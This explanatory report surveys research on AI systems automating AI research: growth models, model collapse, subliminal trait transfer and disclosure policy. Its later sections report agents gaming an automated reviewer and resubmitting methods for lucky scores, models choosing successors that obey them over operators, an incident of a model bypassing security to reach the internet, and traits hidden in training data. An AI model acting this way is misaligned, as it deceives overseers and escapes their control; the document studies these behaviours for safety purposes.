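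The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, though both use the same 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training. A different constant ratio would have little effect on the estimates, but a ratio that changed over the years could make both unreliable, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

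Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic that research could get around the shortage of chips. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could support more of them. Eth and Davidson are right if experiments can stay the same size. But better algorithms don't help if experiments have to grow with the leading models, because an algorithm that doubles the value of each chip in an experiment also doubles it in the full training run. The company can then run no more full-sized experiments than before.

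A language model could get more research out of each chip by learning to predict the results of large training runs from smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a researcher who can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. Agents that extrapolate better than people would therefore ease the compute bottleneck, though changes that help small models often fail on large ones.

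### Other limits on the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways acceleration could start and then stop. In one, agents speed up only part of the work, and the rest limits the total gain, as in Amdahl's law. The result is a "growth spurt" that ends unless agents start to improve the other parts too. Kernels are a likely example, since the chip's theoretical speed also limits how much faster they can become.

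In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Agents pick the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements, so their early successes may be weak evidence of how they will do on harder ones. But agents also improve, and a better agent may be able to make some of those harder improvements.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks in the paper's model depend on one another, efficiency gains alone reach the same limit as unlimited labour with *σ* = 0.5. An explosion also requires the human share of tasks to keep shrinking. Even then, shortages of chips for experiments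 and training, which the model leaves out, could stop it.

Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to show their value. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues work through, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further achieves nothing. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest efficiency gains grow with scale points in this direction. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected to keep adding chips. If the chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work without them.

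A company with a better model earns more money, which it can spend on chips and data to loosen some of these limits. This creates a second loop, which is slower than the software loop because earning the money and building data centres takes time.

### Estimates of the loop today

Eth and Davidson conclude from past data on algorithms that the feedback from each improvement to the next could overcome diminishing returns once AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden build on this conclusion, but both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

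Cunningham and colleagues ask about the loop as it works now, with people still doing much of the research. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three numbers:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *ε* with subscripts *R,C* measures how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and *ε* with subscripts *C,A* measures how strongly capability responds to software quality. In the simple growth model, their product was assumed to be 1, which leaves *r* > 1.

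They estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* comes out at about 1, right on the dividing line. But published estimates of software progress vary widely. If research effort triples each year in every case, they imply very different values:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
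|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| First stage, leading models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| First stage, the estimate used | 3 times | 1.00 | The same |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.10 | 0.70 times |

The last column applies the simple growth model, which assumes that AI does all the research and chips don't limit progress. Even with these assumptions, we can't determine from current data which side of the line *r* is on.

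Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's relation to training compute gives about 6.5 for *ε* with *C,A*. With *r* = 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Over roughly this period, Anthropic's researchers came to believe that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research about twelve times as productive. In later informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated a multiple of around 12, but for a newer internal model. That model presumably scores higher, so it would need a larger multiple to reach the threshold.

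The 9% average over 16 points is probably too high, since the researchers may have overestimated their gains and labour is only one part of research effort. The current return could still be above 9%, because newer models seem to add more per point. As an illustration, if the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

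In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much research speeds up when models improve. Companies could help measure this by publishing how they divide spending between staff, experiments and agents. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, but it hasn't disclosed the share itself.

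Cunningham and colleagues' result is compatible with Eth and Davidson's because the two concern different stages. The loop could be too weak today but become strong enough when agents need much less human help. Whitfill and Wu's work adds a condition to both results, since a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration at either stage. The acceleration might also be narrow, with rapid progress on coding, mathematics and other work that a program can check, but much less on tasks where success is hard to measure.

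### Training on a model's own output

The growth model leaves out training data, and a successor could be worse than its predecessor if its data deteriorate, however fast the research goes. This can happen through "model collapse", a gradual loss of quality and variety when each model learns mainly from the previous model's output.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears in one in a thousand of a model's outputs, and the model's successor trains on a thousand of them. There is a 37% chance that none of those outputs contains the phrase. If none does, a successor that copies the frequencies in its training data will never produce the phrase, and neither will any later model that learns only from that successor.

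Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, 2026) stress that the outcome depends on how developers use the generated text. Replacing the old data with it can cause collapse, while adding it to the old data can have quite different effects. In their simplest model, a share *α* of each generation's training signal comes from an outside source, and each generation multiplies the initial error by 1 − *α*. With *α* = 10%, about 35% of the error remains after ten generations and 12% after twenty. The error still shrinks towards zero if the outside share does too, provided that the share falls slowly enough for its sum over the generations to grow without limit.

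A successor that avoids collapse may still be no better than its predecessor, though. Zenil and colleagues argue that improvement needs some standard from outside the model, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a measured result. Agents that tune small language models have such a standard, because they test each change on held-out text. Lee and colleagues' system relies more on the model's own judgment, since the same model does the work and ranks it for training. Lee and colleagues used stronger outside models to assess the final results. Without that check, they couldn't have told whether the model had become a better judge or had merely come to agree with itself.

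### Where knowledge of the architecture enters

Suppose that giving agents the current model's design makes research *m* times as fast. Each doubling then takes 1/*m* as long, but it still takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the doubling before it. With *r* = 0.7 and *m* = 1.35, doublings that would have taken 12, 16 and 22 months take about 9, 12 and 16 months. Disclosing the design therefore delays the slowdown by one doubling but doesn't prevent it.

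A specification probably works like this, or has an even smaller effect. An agent that knows the layer sizes can fit a kernel to them, but knowing the sizes helps little after that. When the successor has different sizes, the developer has to supply a new specification just to keep the same advantage.

For disclosure to change the course of growth, its benefit would have to increase as the software improves. If *m* grows in proportion to *A*^*δ*, the time for each doubling changes by

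$$2^{\,1/r-1-\delta}$$

and acceleration requires *r*(1 + *δ*) > 1. With *r* = 0.9, *δ* must exceed 0.11, which means that each doubling of software quality would have to raise the benefit of disclosure by about 8%. This has the same effect as pushing *r* itself over the line.

Records of past experiments are the most plausible way for each improvement to speed up the next, because every generation adds to them. Records that cover several model sizes could also ease the shortage of chips by letting agents rely more on small experiments. However, the easiest lessons may come from the first few hundred records, in which case the benefit would level off.

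*SelfSearch* has the nearest measurement, though it concerns the harness rather than the architecture. When Yang and colleagues removed the records of earlier edits, mean success fell by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek, about as much as when they kept the original improver. They tested only the agents from the tenth generation, so the result doesn't show whether the records became more useful over time. They also didn't try records from an unrelated agent, which might have helped just as much.

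A developer could measure the trend by giving each new model's agents the same research tasks with and without the design and records, then dividing *C*₁, the resources needed without them, by *C*₂, the resources needed with them. If the ratio stayed at 1.10, the advantage would be constant. Suppose instead that software quality doubles between models and the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.19 and then to 1.28. That increase of about 8% each time would be just enough to sustain growth at *r* = 0.9. The tasks would have to stay equally difficult for each model, since easier tasks for later agents could also raise the ratio.

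## What a model may pass on to its successor

A model that helps to build its successor can pass on its faults, however fast or slow the research goes. Suppose the model tends to agree with whatever a user believes. If it writes example answers for the successor, some of them will show the same tendency, and the successor will probably learn it along with everything else. This can happen without anyone intending it. A model might also have a preference about what the successor should be like, and act on it when it picks the training data. In both cases the fault has to travel through one of the jobs that the model does:

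| Job | How a fault could carry over | What a developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training data | The successor imitates the fault along with the skill | The text itself, and a second successor trained on data from another source |
| Grading or filtering answers | Answers that share the fault get better marks, so training reinforces it | A sample that people grade independently |
| Setting up the run | The data mixture favours one kind of example | Logs of each change and the reason for it |
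| Testing the successor | The tester overlooks a fault that it shares | The same tests with people or an unrelated model as judges |

The jobs that involve data probably carry most of the risk. In a research agenda on supervising AIs that improve AIs, Pope argues that improving a model through better data is riskier than through better algorithms, including architectures. A model gets its behaviour mostly from its training data, while changes to the architecture don't seem to push it toward particular values. For example, replacing attention with a substitute that needs less compute is unlikely to make a model more hostile to users, and developers could still train the new network on human feedback. Pope also argued, around the release of GPT-4, that models were much closer to automating data work than AI research. That argument has weakened since, but the point that behaviour comes mostly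 from training data still seems right.

A small bias can grow if each model filters the training text for the next one. Suppose two viewpoints start with equal shares of the data, and the filter discards 10% of the texts that express the first and 5% of those that express the second. The first viewpoint's share falls from 50% to 48.6% after one round, and to 36.8% after ten if every later model filters what is left with the same bias. Pope worries that the bias would also get stronger, because each model learns from text that already favors one viewpoint. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor would see ten small changes, so it is safer to compare every model with a fixed reference as well.

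Pope also describes "semantic drift", in which a model's words gradually stop meaning what they used to. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, for example, can make a model's final answers more accurate while introducing more mistakes into its written reasoning. Developers who read the reasoning to find out what the model is doing would then have worse evidence.

### A preference carried by numbers

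Reading the training data is the obvious check, but a trait can pass through data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment, which has four steps:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
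2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it often names cats.

The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and it also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the effect, so the signal depends on their order.

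Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass from teacher to student mainly when the two share a base model or start out behaving very similarly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent when both derive from the same model. This matters for successors because developers often train several versions from one base model.

### Why the shared starting point matters

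The mathematical argument starts with two copies of a network, a teacher and a student, that have identical weights. Training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights a small distance, Δ*ᴛ*. When both networks then answer an unrelated question, the teacher's answer differs from the student's by *J*Δ*ᴛ*, to a good approximation. Here *J* is the table of how fast each output changes with each weight.

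The student then takes one training step to make its answer more like the teacher's. With learning rate *η*, its weights move by

$$\Delta_S = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \Delta_T$$

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, we multiply the two movements together:

$$\Delta_T^{\top} \Delta_S = \eta \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore points at least partly in the teacher's direction or is perpendicular to it. If the teacher moved in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, a small enough step by the student can't weaken it.

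For example, suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0, and 3*a* + *b* measures the strength of the trait. The teacher moves to (0.3, 0.1), which gives it a trait of 1. The answer to the unrelated question is 2*a* − *b*, so the teacher's answer is 0.5 and the student's is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves to (0.10, −0.05). Its trait rises to 0.25, even though the question was unrelated to the trait and *b* moved away from the teacher's value.

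If the student starts from different weights, its slopes differ from the teacher's. The square then disappears from the calculation, and the student's step is as likely to weaken the trait as to strengthen it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives essentially the same explanation for why identical starting weights matter.

The proof covers only a small first step. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) follows small networks through many steps on an image task, with 100 repetitions, and attributes the transfer to lasting gradient alignment. The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the number experiment only the teacher's prompt is different.

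In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how a student acquires a trait that a prompt gave its teacher. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers teaches the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the numbers teach an unrelated model so little.

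The teacher would pass on the trait just as well if neither model knew anything about its own design. There is little evidence that a model does better research on an architecture because it is the model's own, but a common origin clearly makes a difference here.

### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets its size. In one test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, the student mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

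Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with this kind of fine-tuning, so it may be less of a risk for a developer who trains all of a successor's weights. But the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service works.

A developer building a line of successors also needs to know whether a trait survives repeated training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this over ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the teacher generated, and used that copy's numbers to train the next copy. They did this in three separate lines.

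| Model | Answers that mention an owl |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0% |
| Teachers | 100% |
| First generation | 55.6% |
| Tenth generation | 21.1% |

The trait faded slowly but was still there after ten rounds. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the filter, so an average teacher might pass on less.

Their other result is more worrying, because it shows that a test under the wrong conditions can miss a trait the model still carries. The researchers had trained every student with Qwen's standard system prompt, the hidden instruction at the start of a conversation. When they removed it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the students' internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. When the researchers added a student's shift to the untouched base model, it mentioned owls in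 18.9% of answers, also without the system prompt. But to find the trait inside the model, the researchers needed to know what they were looking for.

Testing only for the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up related traits instead. The effect also occurs with ordinary text, not just numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano learned from faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, written by a copy of the model that had a particular preference. Two of the five preferences tested passed strongly to the student despite heavy filtering. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a trait passed through ordinary language even between models with different architectures, so data from an unrelated model is safer but may still carry traits.

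### What models choose for a successor

The traits discussed so far pass to a successor without anyone choosing them. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked what models would choose if they could decide what a successor is like. They fine-tuned separate copies of five open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it), training each copy on one of five answers to what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each answer contained no statements of wishes or values.

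In the first successor scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor, will soon retire, and must choose how to train it. The successor can see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that follows the operator. In the second, the model sets the successor's training mixture. It can keep six descriptions of identity in equal shares or raise one of them to half. These are averages over the five models:

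| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Obeys the model first | Follows the operator | Raised its own description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity training | 4% | 0% | 96% | Not applicable |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

Random choice among the seven mixtures would give about 14% in the last column, so the effect is large. The values range from 22 to 47% for gpt-oss and from 51 to 100% for the other four models.

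Hao and Ho conclude that these models try to continue themselves, and that some do so about half the time "against the operator's instruction". But the operator asks for a successor and leaves its configuration to the model, so choosing a continuation doesn't go against the instruction. Choosing a successor that puts the model's instructions above the operator's is more troubling, and the rate of that choice reached 17% among copies that identify with their preferences.

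Another, simpler explanation for the training mixtures is that a model that has just learned "I am my weights" may treat this as the correct description of an AI and teach it for that reason. The copies that identify with a running process raised their own description 69% of the time, although no successor can be the same process.

Hao and Ho tried to separate the two explanations with a third scenario, in which the successor could keep or lose whatever the model identifies with. The copies that identify with their family, goal or preferences chose to keep it at least 94% of the time. But when the researchers asked three of the models to configure the successor of an unrelated system, the trained copies chose almost the same way. The trained copies of gpt-oss preserved the relevant feature in 88 to 94% of answers about their own successor and 82 to 96% about the other system's. This looks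 more like a general preference for continuity than an attempt at self-preservation.

These results are all answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the models had tools or trained anything, and Hao and Ho used one random seed per copy. Stated choices are weak evidence of what a model would do, especially since Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict their own behaviour poorly. A better test would have agents prepare real data for a small successor and record which they choose of several mixtures that serve the task equally well. No one appears to have published such a test.

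### Whether faults grow or shrink

Anthropic considers it possible that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend) could compound as models build their successors. It would become more common and harder to understand, until people lost control. Whether this happens depends on two opposing effects. Suppose each generation multiplies the rate of some fault by *a*, and the developer's corrections then remove a share *c* of it:

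$$m_{n+1} = a(1-c)\,m_n$$

Here *m* is the rate in generation *n*. With *a* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.2, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers occurs about 6 times in 1,000 after ten generations. If the corrections remove 40% instead of 20%, the rate falls to about once in 2,900 answers.

In most measured cases of repeated training, *a* is below 1. In the owl experiment, each generation after the first kept about 86 to 93% of the previous one's rate. Vo and colleagues also describe a study by Roe and colleagues in which seven traits faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where a trait grew, the writing also got worse. But both studies started each generation from a fresh copy of the base model, which may have kept the traits from building up. They also tested imitation, so they provide little evidence about a model that grades its successor's answers and could reward a shared fault every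 time.

Anthropic also describes the opposite possibility, in which capable and well-aligned models find alignment solutions that people have missed, or stop development if they can't find any. It warns that people might be unable to build the tools to tell which of the two was happening.

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open-weight models, with about half an hour of training per attempt. A separate program scored the results and rejected any method that significantly harmed general ability.

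For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts.

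In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The most successful training data contained only about 2,400 examples, from simple templates and public datasets.

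The 65% result is striking, but it does not mean the model is nine-tenths of the way to being safe, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the agent could tune its data to the same audit that produced the score. The agent was also not allowed to change the training method, so it had little use for a specification of the architecture. People chose what to measure, as in the weak-to-strong project.

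Chen, Wen and Kirchner also report confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these became a reported result. The true number could be higher, since Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, and a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

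The researchers also think that relying on such agents could lead alignment to improve more slowly than capability, even if the agents were equally good at improving both. People can build a benchmark only for a fault they have noticed, and some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make tests for them slow.

### The case for keeping people involved

Weston and Foerster propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI to do research with people rather than replace them. They expect this to be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people can steer at every step. A system that improves itself alone might pursue a badly specified goal very efficiently, with no one able to notice.

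The alignment study is evidence against part of the claim about speed. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This result applies to tasks with a ready-made score, though, and the argument for safety depends on someone outside the loop deciding what counts as success, rather than on people having better ideas.

Pope's agenda is more specific about what to supervise. It proposes tracking how behaviour drifts over many rounds of training, building benchmarks for whether a model stays stable when it trains on data it has selected, and keeping a strong connection to human-written data. Pope cites a result from Meta in which keeping just 1% of the earlier training data preserved almost all of a model's performance on earlier tasks. That result is about skills and may not hold for values.

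The main practical objection is that people can't review the work fast enough. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and automated review only partly makes up for it. The company estimates that a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. A person also can't read every example in a large dataset, and reading them wouldn't reveal a preference hidden in numbers.

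However, some of the most important decisions take little time. People can decide what the successor learns about its identity and whom it obeys. Hao and Ho's scenarios leave this to the model. People can also keep the final tests away from the agents that prepare the data, and require a record of which model wrote each batch of training data and which base model it came from. They would then know which data to replace if a trait turned up later.

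## Who should be told how a model is built

A developer that keeps detailed records of how it built a model has to decide who may read them. The possible readers are the model that customers use, the agents that work inside the company, the public (including competitors), and regulators or outside evaluators.

| Recipient | What it usually gets today | What more detail could add to a successor | What withholding costs |
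|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | Its name and a few basic facts | Very little | Users may get invented answers about the design |
| Agents inside the company | Code, running jobs and results | A great deal, since much of the work depends on them | Slower engineering and research |
| Public and competitors | Full specifications of open-weight models, little about closed ones | Fewer experiments for rivals to repeat | Outsiders can't check or reproduce results |
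| Regulators and evaluators | Documents on request, or access under an agreement | Nothing directly, unless it leaks | Nobody checks the company's claims about risk |

### What developers publish

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, described a transformer trained to predict the next token and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in earlier years. The company promised to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on whether to publish them.

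Developers of open-weight models can't keep the architecture secret, because nobody can run the weights without it. Alibaba's 2026 model card for Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gives a specification but not the reasons for it, so a rival trying to improve on the design would still have to repeat many of Alibaba's experiments. OpenAI published the architecture of gpt-oss-120b when it released the weights, so a company may disclose the architecture of one model while keeping another's secret.

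A few groups publish much more. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. The Marin project runs its experiments in public, including those that fail. Records like these probably help an agent more than a specification does, because results from closely related models improved agents' proposals considerably.

A developer can't publish an architecture for human researchers and keep it from its competitors' models. The description can enter the training text of any later model, and a model that finished training earlier can find it through a web search. Outsiders have also inferred some facts about the design of closed models without the developers' help.

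### The chatbot and the agent may be the same model

Telling a deployed chatbot its architecture is almost the same as telling the public, because users can often get a chatbot to repeat what is in its prompt. The chatbot has little use for the information, since it isn't building a successor, and withholding it does little harm. Users who ask may get an elaborate made-up answer, as Khadangi did, but a developer can train the model to say it doesn't know.

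Keeping the design from the chatbot does little to slow work on a successor, because the company may also use the same weights for its internal agents. If an engineer at Anthropic gives a copy of Claude access to the training code, it can look up how many layers it has, even if a copy talking to a customer can't give that number. The customer's copy learns nothing from this unless Anthropic later trains the model on records of the session.

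To limit what its agents know, a company would have to restrict their access to its files. An agent that repairs a data pipeline may need only the code for that pipeline, but one that writes kernels needs the layer sizes, and one that traces crashes may have to look almost anywhere. Restrictions make more sense for weights and experimental records, which are more valuable and aren't needed for many tasks. Leaks are a real danger. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes a 2026 incident in which an internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

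### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic gives some outsiders information that it won't publish. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company can't make everything relevant to safety public, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators, who aren't allowed to hold equity in the company, examine the material and publish their conclusions.

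Anthropic's closest arrangement is with METR. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly as the company's own risk assessment teams do, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly describe and dispute these removals, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed content. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit with less access, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

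These terms would let METR use architectural details to reach a judgement without passing them to Anthropic's competitors. But readers would then have to trust METR. In its separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. METR's staff also disagreed about the findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and outsiders can't settle that disagreement without the data.

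Access also let METR correct a misleading impression. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers of the public version, which said "less than two", could not have made that calculation. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these arrangements but argues that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Even a well-intentioned company has intellectual property to protect, which makes access expensive and awkward.

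### The case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defends the removals from METR's assessment partly on safety grounds. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argues that helping other developers go faster would make the risks worse, though he accepts that the removals make METR's work harder to check.

The best reply is that a company has commercial reasons to hide the same facts, so outsiders can't tell which motive led it to remove a particular one. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time. McCandlish's argument is strong for the details of an efficient training method, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for overall measurements, such as how much agents speed up research, because a rival can't learn from them how to achieve the same result.

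Theft is another reason for secrecy, and research insights are harder to protect than weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a security team can watch for a transfer of that size. But a finding such as "deeper models need larger batches" fits in one sentence, which an employee who changes jobs can remember. A company can therefore probably delay the spread of such insights but not prevent it. Every researcher who knows an insight could already leak it, so sharing it with an evaluator bound by confidentiality adds little risk.

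### The case for openness

Safety research often depends on details that only the developer has. For example, outsiders can't tell whether subliminal learning in GPT-4o depends on the form of fine-tuning, as it seems to in Qwen, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

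Companies could reply that they can publish safety methods without publishing the design of their best models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects competitors to adopt good safety techniques once a company publishes them. Publishing only the method is enough for a test or monitoring method that suits any model, but not when the result depends on how the developer trained a particular one.

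In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also argues for outside checks, calling embedded evaluators the key step for verifying whether companies keep their commitments. A supporter of secrecy can accept this, because such checks don't require publication. The remaining disagreement is about how many independent groups should have access and what happens if they reach different conclusions.

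The Allen Institute for AI releases complete materials for its models so that others can reproduce them. Almost nobody except a competitor can afford to repeat a leading company's full training run, so publishing the complete recipe would help rivals more than independent scientists. But universities can repeat small experiments, which show whether a claimed improvement is real. Companies could publish more of these and keep back their larger-scale results, though even small experiments would save rivals some work.

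### What European law requires

The EU AI Act gives regulators a right to information that the public doesn't have. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must keep technical documentation, which includes:

- the architecture and the number of parameters (the weights)
- the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons for them
- information about the training data
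- the computing resources used in training and the energy consumption.

The company must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Other companies that build the model into their products receive a shorter set, which also covers the architecture and number of parameters. The public gets a summary of the training content. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

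Under the Act, a developer doesn't have to prepare either set of documents if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable ones.

The reasons a developer must give for its design choices could reveal more than the parameter count, because they might show which alternatives it tried. But these rules cover what the company tells officials and business customers, and they don't address whether the model has read its own documentation.

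### Thresholds for AI research

Leading companies have also written safety frameworks that set out when a model's ability to do AI research requires stronger protection. The versions below date from between April 2025 and 2026:

| Framework | Thresholds for AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High": as much help as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
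| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or the model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | "Dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which Anthropic's reports compare with a doubling of the pace |

None of these thresholds depends on what a model knows about itself. A separate part of Google DeepMind's framework comes closest, as it covers whether a model can work out details of its deployment and use them to avoid oversight. Those details concern how people monitor the model, and it could learn them without knowing how many layers it has.

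The choice between measuring ability and measuring effect still matters for disclosure. Testing a model on public research tasks measures only its general skill, *C*₀ − *C*₁. Measuring how much faster the company's own research goes captures the total saving, *C*₀ − *C*₂, including anything the agents gain from private code and records. A model could therefore fall below a threshold in public tests but exceed it inside the company. An evaluator can discover this only by testing the model with the same information the company's agents have.

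thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read Anthropic's policy alongside METR's assessment and concluded that the company appears to have crossed its threshold already. Whether it has depends on METR's estimate of the acceleration, which has a wide margin of error. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy.

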